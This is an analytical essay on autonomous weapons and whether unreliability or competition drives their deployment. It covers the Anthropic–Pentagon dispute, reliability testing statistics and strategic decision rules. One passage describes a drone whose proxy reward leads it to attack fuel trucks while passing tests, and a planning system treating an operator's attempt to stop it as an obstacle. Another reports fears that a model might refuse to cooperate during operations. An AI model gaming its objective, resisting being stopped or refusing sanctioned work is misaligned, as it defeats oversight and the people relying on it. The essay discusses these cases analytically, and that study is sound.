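# Autonomous weapons: does unreliability hold back deployment, or does competition override it?

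## The two claims and the terms they rest on

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without any further human decision once a person has activated it. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. People disagree about what will happen as AI improves. One view is that militaries will not soon hand lethal decisions to machines, whatever anyone intends, because the machines are not reliable enough. The opposing view is that fear of a rival, and the wish to deter it, will lead militaries to field such weapons before they are reliable.

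### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two views clashed publicly in February 2026, in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a large language model, which is an AI system that learns from text to produce text and can carry out tasks when given access to software tools. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for that work prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*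 (2026). On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a February 26 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," and that the company had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. As a separate reason, he wrote that these weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they would need do not exist yet. In a television interview replayed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, he said that nobody has solved a "basic unpredictability"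 in AI models.

The Pentagon's case was partly about control. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable," but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the military case in a podcast. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an incoming object. He also described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could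 oppose that. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered an exception first for the missile and then for a drone swarm, and he concluded that exceptions do not work because he cannot predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

The two men disagreed less about the weapons themselves than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei accepted that the country might need them. Michael said that autonomous warfare will be real "someday," that early versions are appearing now, and that the military is working out how much autonomy to allow at each level of risk. They disagreed about who decides when a model is good enough, and whether a contract should settle that for each use. Michael's missile is the easiest case for his side, because a human really is too slow and a mistake in empty space does little harm. A swarm of armed drones over a town involves the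 same time pressure, but a mistake there could do far more harm, so the argument for the missile does not apply to it.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk." The label lets the government shut a supplier out of defense contracts, and Anthropic is the first US company to receive it, as The Decoder noted in *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On August 27 a court in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October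 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse one, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending in November.

The actions of Anthropic's competitors matter at least as much to the larger question as the judges' decisions. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. Anthropic had judged its product too unreliable for a use, and the Pentagon went to other suppliers. This is some evidence that competition overrides concerns about unreliability, but it is weak, because signing an "all lawful use" clause doesn't mean that a company has built a weapon or that the military has fielded one.

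### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Both sides used words that have technical meanings in US policy, which come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, and engaging means, in practice, attacking. As Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, the Harpy arguably meets this definition, since its operators launched it without naming the radar it would strike.

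A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. It may still, by itself, track objects, point out possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, or provide terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone or missile over the last stretch. For example, in earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself in its attack, a human pilot flew it most of the way and picked the target, and the guidance software could continue the pursuit on the final dive even if the radio link failed.

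A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to a human, who decides. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product in which Claude has been one component, combines satellite images, ship positions and intelligence reports so that commanders can plan operations. Because decision-support systems are not weapons, the directive does not apply to them. A program that listed targets for an officer to approve in a hurry could therefore influence many strikes and still fall outside the rules on autonomy in weapons.

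The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous," the phrase at the center of the dispute, and the phrase has no agreed meaning elsewhere. Anthropic used it for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons also includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Michael's base-defense laser, with a soldier at the off switch, is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense but possibly not "fully autonomous" in Anthropic's. Defenses of roughly that kind are also exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The two sides may have spent part of their negotiation arguing over a weapon that the wording of Anthropic's restriction did not cover.

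Autonomy is also hard to classify because it depends on permission as well as engineering. The Altius drones made by Anduril, a US defense company, can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, but an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. If a drone's owner dropped that requirement, the same drone would count as autonomous, and an outside observer would see no difference in the hardware.

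The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. The Defense Department's examples are a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and a general class such as "any tank of this model" does not qualify. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected or are choosing targets for themselves.

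Because of these ambiguities, two people who agree on every fact can describe the evidence differently, one claiming that autonomous weapons have existed for thirty years and the other that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous one. A workable test, based on the Pentagon's definition, is to ask who selected the particular target. The definition's wording may change, since a 2026 presidential memorandum orders the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

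### Reliability, robustness and the ways a weapon fails

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A reliability figure means little without those qualifications. Suppose a weapon performs correctly in 99 of every 100 engagements on a clear day at a test range. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 such engagements is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If every copy runs the same software, failures may not be independent. One fault can make many copies fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure, and the average failure rate then gives little idea of how many could fail at once.

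Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions differ from those in testing. An image recognizer trained on pictures of tanks in summer may do badly in snow. This gap between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. In war, the enemy causes some of this shift deliberately, through camouflage, concealment, jamming and decoys. A weapon can therefore be highly reliable on its test range but not robust at all. The Pentagon asks for both reliability and robustness, and says testing must give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures."

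Anthropic's phrase "not reliable enough" could refer to several kinds of failure. A weapon can fail to engage its target, as when an interceptor does not fire or a drone loses its target and crashes. It can hit the wrong thing, such as a bus or a friendly vehicle. The directive calls this an unintended engagement, a term that includes unacceptable levels of damage to bystanders. An enemy can also turn the weapon against its owner by breaking into its software or feeding it false signals.

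All of these fears appeared in the litigation. Anthropic worried mainly that a weapon would hit the wrong target, while the government worried that it would do nothing. Michael argued that the values Anthropic trains into Claude could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons," and the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Part of the evidence for that fear was weak, such as refusals at a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the version for national security users. The government also claimed at first that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had delivered, which would have let the company turn them against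 their owner. It later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded.

Reducing one kind of failure often increases another. A drone that fires only when its software is 99 percent sure of a target will hit fewer buses but let more tanks escape than one with a lower threshold. In its definition of failure, the U.S. Department of Defense explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not preventing them entirely by never engaging. Calling a weapon "reliable enough" is therefore partly a judgment about which errors are worth accepting, which engineers cannot settle by measurement alone.

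Different failures also harm different people. A military may lose a battle if the weapon it bought does nothing. If the weapon kills foreign civilians, they suffer most of the harm, although the military may also damage its reputation, face legal consequences and waste ammunition. Some writers argue that militaries will avoid unreliable weapons out of self-interest. That argument is clearly stronger for duds and hijacked weapons than for weapons that hit the wrong people.

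### Unreliability and malice

Unreliability is a different problem from malice, which has two senses here. The first is hostile intent in the user. A government that wants to massacre civilians would want a weapon that hits exactly what it is told to hit, so greater reliability makes that danger worse. In the interview that WBUR replayed, Amodei raised a worry of this sort alongside his technical one, asking who would oversee a large army of drones that needs no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Better accuracy would not address this worry, which is about the people who command the drones and the loss of soldiers who might refuse an order.

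The other sense is a machine having harmful aims of its own, like the rebellious robots of fiction. The claim that unreliability holds back deployment does not depend on such aims, because a drone can mistake a tractor for a tank without having any. The claim would stand even if every commander were decent and no machine had aims, so doubts about rebellious machines are not a reason to reject it.

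The Anthropic litigation depended on a legal version of this distinction. One statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and the California court read it as requiring a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The appeals court held that this statute requires no hostile intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed. On the majority's reading, a well-meaning company can be a security risk simply because its product might not perform when soldiers need it.

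One kind of failure fits neither category neatly. Suppose engineers train a drone's software by rewarding it whenever its camera records a burning vehicle. In training, the burning vehicles are all enemy tanks. In the field, the software goes after fuel trucks because they burn easily. Nobody meant any harm, and no component broke. The drone has learned a goal close to the intended one and is pursuing it well. It is unreliable by the definition above, since it does not do what it is meant to do. But unlike errors caused by a worn part or a blurred image, its errors are systematic, and every copy makes them. Better sensors and planning would make it more dangerous. It may also pass its tests if the test range contains only tanks, because the two goals lead to the same behavior there.

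In those respects it resembles a hostile agent, though it has no hostile intent. A system that plans ahead could in principle treat an operator's attempt to stop it as an obstacle, but for weapons that possibility remains speculative. A milder problem, divergence from the goals of the people who trained the system, is well established for language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that these models can produce such responses, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The Pentagon's testing rules call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior," which would include failures of this kind if testing triggered them.

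### Deterrence and three separate questions

The case for fielding weapons early relies on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack before it begins. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack would fail. Michael's missile interceptor and base-defense laser work this way if rivals know about them. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return, whether or not the attack succeeds, as with a fleet of armed drones that would strike the attacker's own bases. Both depend on what rivals believe, so rivals must know about a weapon for it to deter them, but even a mediocre weapon can work if they overestimate it or can't take the risk.

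The debate over autonomous weapons tends to mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether unreliability limits deployment, and the evidence for that is what militaries have bought, tested, fielded and canceled. The second is whether it should limit deployment, which depends on who suffers from the errors and how often human soldiers make the same ones. The third is whether an unreliable weapon can deter, which depends on the rival's beliefs and on how the weapon fails. A military might field a weapon that it should have kept in the laboratory, and the weapon might still deter. Amodei argued that unreliability should hold these weapons back for now, while Michael's scenarios assume an interceptor that works.

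## Reliability theory: what testing can and cannot show

Amodei's objection and Michael's missile interceptor example both depend on being able to tell how often a weapon fails. Militaries learn this mainly by testing, and fairly simple statistics limits how much a test can establish, especially about the rare, serious failures that people worry about most.

### How many trials a claim requires

If a weapon works with probability R in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. A weapon that fails once in a hundred uses has about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through ten trials without a failure, so ten clean trials are hardly any evidence that a weapon fails less often than that.

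A tester therefore picks n large enough that a weapon no better than R would probably fail at least once. Call the probability of catching such a weapon C, the confidence level. Then 1 − Rⁿ = C, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence, a claim of 99 percent reliability takes 299 trials without a single failure, and a claim of 99.9 percent takes 2,995. A handy shortcut at this confidence level is to divide 3 by the failure rate, so cutting the claimed failure rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The documentation for reliability, a Python package for such calculations, gives the same figure of 2,995 and warns that any failure during the test defeats the claim. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support 99 percent.

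The 95 percent means that a weapon with less than 99 percent reliability would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 percent chance of being at least 99 percent reliable. A military that insisted on this standard would also reject many weapons that met the reliability requirement. A weapon that is 99.5 percent reliable, with half the permitted failure rate, would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22 percent of the time.

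In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Their baseline was the rate for human drivers on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Proving safety takes longer for safer cars because there are fewer failures to count.

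A military may be content with 99 percent reliability, and it can afford 299 trials of a cheap drone much more easily than 299 trials of a large missile that is destroyed each time. Simulation helps if it is realistic enough, and so does evidence from before the trials. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from what engineers can already justify believing about a system, then makes the least favorable assumptions consistent with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how this could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount, provided confidence is already fairly high. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, defends the approach as more realistic than RAND's, since nobody builds a car without precautions, but adds that strong claims are still hard to prove.

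The formula also assumes independent trials, which are hard to arrange. Three hundred flights over the same field on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and found that, in some cases, a system that had never failed deserved less confidence than one that had failed a few times. This is because a perfect record may reflect nearly identical tests rather than a good system.

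### Why the count restarts

A trial count applies only to the system that was tested, under the conditions of the tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires that test results supporting a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is stricter. In its worked example, a failure count covers one software version in one "slice" of operation, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 meters per second, and a car going slightly faster is in a different slice.

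An update therefore leaves a weapon's record in doubt. If the change only fixed one fault, the old trials are still very useful, and statisticians have methods for carrying evidence forward when they can argue that a change was an improvement. This is difficult to argue for software that learns from data, because retraining it on pictures of snow may also change how it processes pictures of sand. Without such an argument, the trials must start again from zero. A manufacturer that updated a drone's software every month and wanted to claim 99.9 percent reliability for each version would need about 100 clean trials a day.

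A new theater or new enemy camouflage has the same effect even if nobody touches the software, because either one causes distribution shift.

The Pentagon's own testers accept much of this. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a fact sheet from the department's chief digital and AI office, acknowledges that complexity "makes testing all operating conditions impossible" and that systems and their surroundings will keep changing. It calls for testing to continue after fielding. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since December 2024, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools such testing needs as "still emerging."

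Testing after fielding makes sense for an office assistant, but with a weapon, some of the evidence about how it fails will come from war. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version, which other researchers proposed for self-driving cars. Developers deploy a few vehicles first and add more only as the record of safe driving grows, which limits the damage while they know least about the vehicles. A military could do the same with a new drone in peacetime, but in a war it would be under pressure to expand sooner.

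### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time

A component can score well in tests without the weapon working well. CNAS, a Washington security policy think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not reflect its performance in operation (CNAS, 2025). One reason is the base rate, which here means the share of objects in a drone's view that are real targets.

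Suppose a drone uses a classifier, software that sorts what the drone sees into targets and everything else. The classifier detects 95 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects, and the drone attacks everything it flags. Here is what happens when the drone looks at 100,000 objects.

| Real targets among the objects | Targets correctly attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
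|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (2,000) | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 0.2% (200) | 190 | 998 | 84% |

Suppose a weapon's software attacks 95 percent of the real targets it sees and 1 percent of the harmless objects. If 1 object in 50 is a real target, about a third of its attacks are wrong. If 1 in 500 is, about five in six are wrong, because when targets are scarce, 1 percent of the harmless objects can outnumber 95 percent of the targets. If half the objects were real targets, as might be true over an armored column, only about 1 percent of the attacks would be wrong.

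If only 0.2 percent of objects are targets, reducing wrong attacks to 5 percent of all attacks would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower. By the trial formula, showing that rate with 95 percent confidence would require testing the drone on 29,956 harmless objects without one false alarm. The test objects would have to be like those the drone will meet in use, including whatever the enemy puts there to fool it.

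Overall accuracy hides the problem. In the second case the classifier is right about 99 percent of the objects, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8 percent of them. Engineers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate in an ROC curve, but Salako and Muhammad caution that such curves can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. A buyer should ask what share of attacks would be wrong in the place where the weapon will be used, which laboratory tests alone cannot show.

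Combat records may not supply the evidence either. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record when a system failed but not how, so that a false alarm and a miss look alike. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to be cautious. They also point out that if a car brakes and no crash follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, after a drone destroys a truck, there may be nobody there to check what the truck was carrying, and if the drone fails to spot a hidden tank, no one may ever find out.

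### When many copies fail together

Suppose a military launches 1,000 weapons, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, from faults such as loose wires or cracked lenses, about 10 will fail, usually between 4 and 16. The chance that all 1,000 fail is negligible.

Now suppose that the 1 percent comes from a single fault in software that every weapon runs, and that conditions on the day trigger it either in all of them or in none. There is then a 99 percent chance that no weapon fails and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of failures is still 10, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about 99, compared with about 3 when failures are independent.

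Failures in real fleets will fall somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two weapons, and p is the chance that each one fails, the variance of the number of failures among n weapons is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,000 weapons, a correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 51 and the standard deviation by about 7.

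A commander can plan for 10 failures by launching a few spares, but spares that run the same software don't help against a shared fault. The harm may also grow faster than the number of failures. An army can survive 10 drones attacking its own vehicles, but 1,000 could destroy it. Two fleets with the same average failure rate can therefore pose very different risks to their owners.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a near-disaster of this kind in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

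Scharre argues that people rarely fail like this, because thousands of soldiers will not all make the same mistake at the same moment. That is broadly right, but soldiers share maps, orders and training, and a wrong map can mislead a whole air force. Machines running the same software have much more in common. Running several different programs across a fleet would reduce this overlap, but each program would need its own 299 or 2,995 trials.

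### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

Statistics works best on failures that a test can produce, while the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory covers failures that nobody thought to look for. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems whose parts interact in ways too complex to foresee and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

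His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

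Scharre's report applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He assumes the weapons usually work and can be used lawfully, and asks what happens when they fail. His central idea is damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when someone stops it. This harm depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition supply, range and speed, how quickly a person can intervene, and how many identical weapons are operating at once.

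He compares four weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking software, with the same error rate, but could do different amounts of damage if it failed. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that its crew knows or suspects is there. The Harpy circles for over two and a half hours and selects its target without human input. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles, one of which needs a person to approve each shot. If the software began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM crew could stop firing after the first mistake, and so could the person approving the drone's shots. Each Harpy could hit only one wrong target, but it might be impossible to recall those already in the air. The drone that needed no approval could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

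In this account, a human who approves each shot works like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. The person may not prevent the first mistake but can stop the weapon from repeating it. Scharre admits that a person is too slow to do this against a barrage of missiles, and that it is difficult when the enemy jams the radio link. He concludes that the military need must be quite high to justify a fully autonomous weapon. But he notes that a country whose survival is at stake may quite logically accept larger risks, and he doesn't claim that militaries will hold back.

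His argument is stronger for systems that are heavily used or run on large programs. If a weapon had a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter, a million encounters would produce about 100 attacks. After US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a Pentagon advisory board put the number of possible encounters in that war in the millions. Scharre writes that rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to as few as 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code. Even at the lower rate, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

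The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which is a weakness because a government deciding whether to field a weapon next year needs to know. An accident that is "inevitable over a long enough time" could happen next month or in 500 years, so no safe record, however long, could refute the theory.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more hopeful. These organizations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few accidents, which the researchers credit to thorough training, constant attention to what could go wrong, and learning from near misses. The US submarine force is the best military case. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, when an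 admiral reported these figures to Congress, it had lost only one more submarine, the *Scorpion*, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

So accident rates can fall a long way, and Perrow's theory does not show that autonomous weapons must stay as dangerous as their early versions. But Scharre doubts that many militaries could copy the submariners, and the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets have had far more accidents. The submariners' approach may also be hard to apply to attack drones, because makers can produce them by the thousand and change their software overnight, and an enemy tries to make them fail. Submarines are expensive, few in number and slow to change, and nobody tampers with their welds in peacetime.

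Organizations can also be wrong about how safe their systems are. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The loss of *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger* suggests the engineers were closer. Managers under pressure to field a weapon may overestimate its reliability in the same way, and a test program too small to detect rare failures will not reveal the error.

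### Wood's objection: reliable for whom?

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability can only be judged for a given task and a given user. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often for a marine who keeps it clean than for a beginner. Wood thinks much of the debate over autonomous weapons starts from the mistaken assumption that a weapon has a reliability of its own. He is responding to critics who say these weapons are too unreliable to tell soldiers from civilians.

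Wood also argues that some apparent failures of machines are failures of the people who use them. An anti-radiation missile heads for the strongest radio source in its view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where there are both, and it hits the civilian one, the missile has behaved as it always does. He concludes that the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons. A machine sent to clear a purely military trench within a short time may be no worse than the artillery that would otherwise shell the trench.

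The base-rate example supports him. The classifier was the same in both rows of the table, but the share of wrong attacks rose from a third to five in six because the weapon was used in a different place. A blanket claim that it is "95 percent accurate" is therefore close to useless, but an officer who understands this can make the weapon much safer by choosing where to use it.

The trial formula is less helpful to Wood's argument. If reliability depends on the task, the place and the crew, evidence has to cover each of them. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three levels of training make 60 combinations, and 299 trials of each come to 17,940. Some of that evidence would carry over between combinations, but by no means all. His argument therefore weakens blanket assurances about autonomous weapons as much as it weakens blanket condemnations.

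Common-mode failure is an even harder problem for Wood's view. A skilled crew can work around known limits, but not around a fault that nobody has discovered. The F-22 pilots were highly trained, but their training could not keep the computers running. Wood could reply that competent commanders would launch fewer weapons at a time, and that would help. But the comparison he asks for has to include whether mistakes happen singly or all at once. If only averages are compared, 10 scattered failures count the same as a 1 percent chance of 1,000 simultaneous ones.

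Wood and Scharre disagree partly because they compare autonomous weapons with different things. Scharre compares an autonomous drone with the same drone when a person approves each shot, while Wood's example is artillery. Which comparison is fair depends on what the military would do without the autonomous weapon. If jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can approve the drone's shots, and artillery may be the only alternative.

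### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

A human baseline for judging autonomous weapons has to include human error. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives two cases in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994 American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the incident. In 1999, partly because of faulty maps, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists.

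Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" over each attack. Cummings replies that a frightened pilot with seconds to decide has very little meaningful control, and she proposes meaningful human certification instead. In advance, a senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions under which it may be attacked. Separately, the makers and the military would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. The testing would have to use international standards, which do not exist yet. The weapon would also need strong protection against hacking.

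She thinks weapons aimed at fixed and well-mapped targets already meet the standard. The Tomahawk cruise missile can fly over 1,000 miles and hit a building to within meters, more accurately than a pilot. She judged in 2019 that image recognition based on machine learning was nowhere near good enough for moving or unexpected targets, but argued that if machines ever proved better than people, militaries would be obliged to use them. The Tomahawk's record, however, provides little evidence about machines that choose their own targets, because a Tomahawk flying to a building that a person picked is a semi-autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

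Certification would also face all of these statistical problems. If people misidentify 1 target in 100, showing that a machine does better takes at least 299 trials without an error. If they misidentify 1 in 1,000, it takes 2,995. At about $1 million per missile, the price of a Tomahawk, the larger test would cost about $3 billion. Kalra and Paddock could look up how often human drivers kill people, but nobody keeps a comparable count of how often soldiers misidentify targets, so the error rate a machine would have to beat is uncertain. A certificate would cover only one version of the software and one range of conditions. Certification also requires a test method, and Cummings, who proposes it, writes that engineers do not know how to test these systems for possible errors.

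Cummings's testing proposal is more practical than it may appear, because it allows a military to certify a weapon for a narrow use and withhold approval for a wide one. An interceptor that fires only at objects moving at missile speed in empty sky has few harmless objects to confuse with its targets, and its makers can stage many trials. A drone that searches for vehicles around a town has neither advantage. Cummings would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which gives them less reason to pay for the extra trials.

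## Strategic theory: when a rival makes it rational to field early

### Why commanders have reason to wait

Even if testing cannot settle how often a weapon will fail, a military has a selfish reason to keep a faulty one out of service. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomy in weapons, made this case in a 2026 interview, Jordan Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he said, and unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well." Commanders and operators have strong reasons to get a weapon right because their lives may depend on it. Horowitz would consider an autonomous weapon ready once it is at least as good as the weapons already in use. He finds it hard to imagine one that runs on a language model passing the Pentagon's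 review.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the people who choose a weapon suffer when it fails, which is truer of duds than of weapons that hit foreign civilians. The second is that commanders can foresee failures, which is doubtful for rare faults and for faults shared by many copies. The third is that commanders can safely wait, but a brigade that is losing ground may prefer a drone that works half the time to one that jamming has made useless.

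Horowitz accepts some of these limits. He is not very worried about an unreliable American drone swarm, but he says other militaries may be a concern. He calls autonomy over the last stretch "an absolute necessity" where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, as in Ukraine. He also thinks the training and procedures that make soldiers careful do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, who may trust decision-support software too much.

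### A simple decision rule

A small calculation can show how much a rival changes the choice. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any real weapon. Suppose a military can field a weapon now or wait. The weapon works with probability p, which brings a gain V, and otherwise fails, which brings a loss L. If the military waits, a rival fields its own weapon first with probability q, at a cost D to the military that waited. Fielding now is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and waiting is worth −qD. Fielding is the better choice when

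p > (L − qD) / (V + L)

Let V be 10 and L be 40, so a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. The table shows the lowest reliability at which fielding is worthwhile.

| Situation | The weapon must work at least |
|---|---|
| No rival | 80% of the time |
| Even chance that a rival fields first, at a cost of 30 | 50% |
| Same rival, but the weapon averts that cost only if it works | 62% |
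| Same rival, and the military ignores half the loss from failure | 17% |

In the second row, a military at the 50 percent mark expects to lose 15 by fielding the weapon and 15 by waiting. It may field a weapon it expects to do it more harm than good, because waiting looks just as bad. Reliability still matters under this rule, because the required reliability falls to zero only when qD is as large as L, for example if there is an even chance of a loss of 80. A loss that large fits a state that fears for its survival better than one that fears losing a lead in drones.

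The rule also generously assumes that fielding the weapon removes the rival's threat even if the weapon then fails. If it removes the threat only by working, the condition becomes p > L / (V + L + qD). The threshold then falls to 62 percent instead of 50, and no finite threat can bring it to zero. Which version is right depends partly on whether a weapon that may fail can still deter. The chance that another year of work will produce a better weapon can also make waiting more valuable, which raises the threshold.

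The last row is the most worrying. If half the loss falls on foreign civilians and the military ignores that half, the bar is 67 percent without a rival and 17 percent with one, even though the weapon is as dangerous as before. Horowitz's argument is weakest in this case.

### The security dilemma

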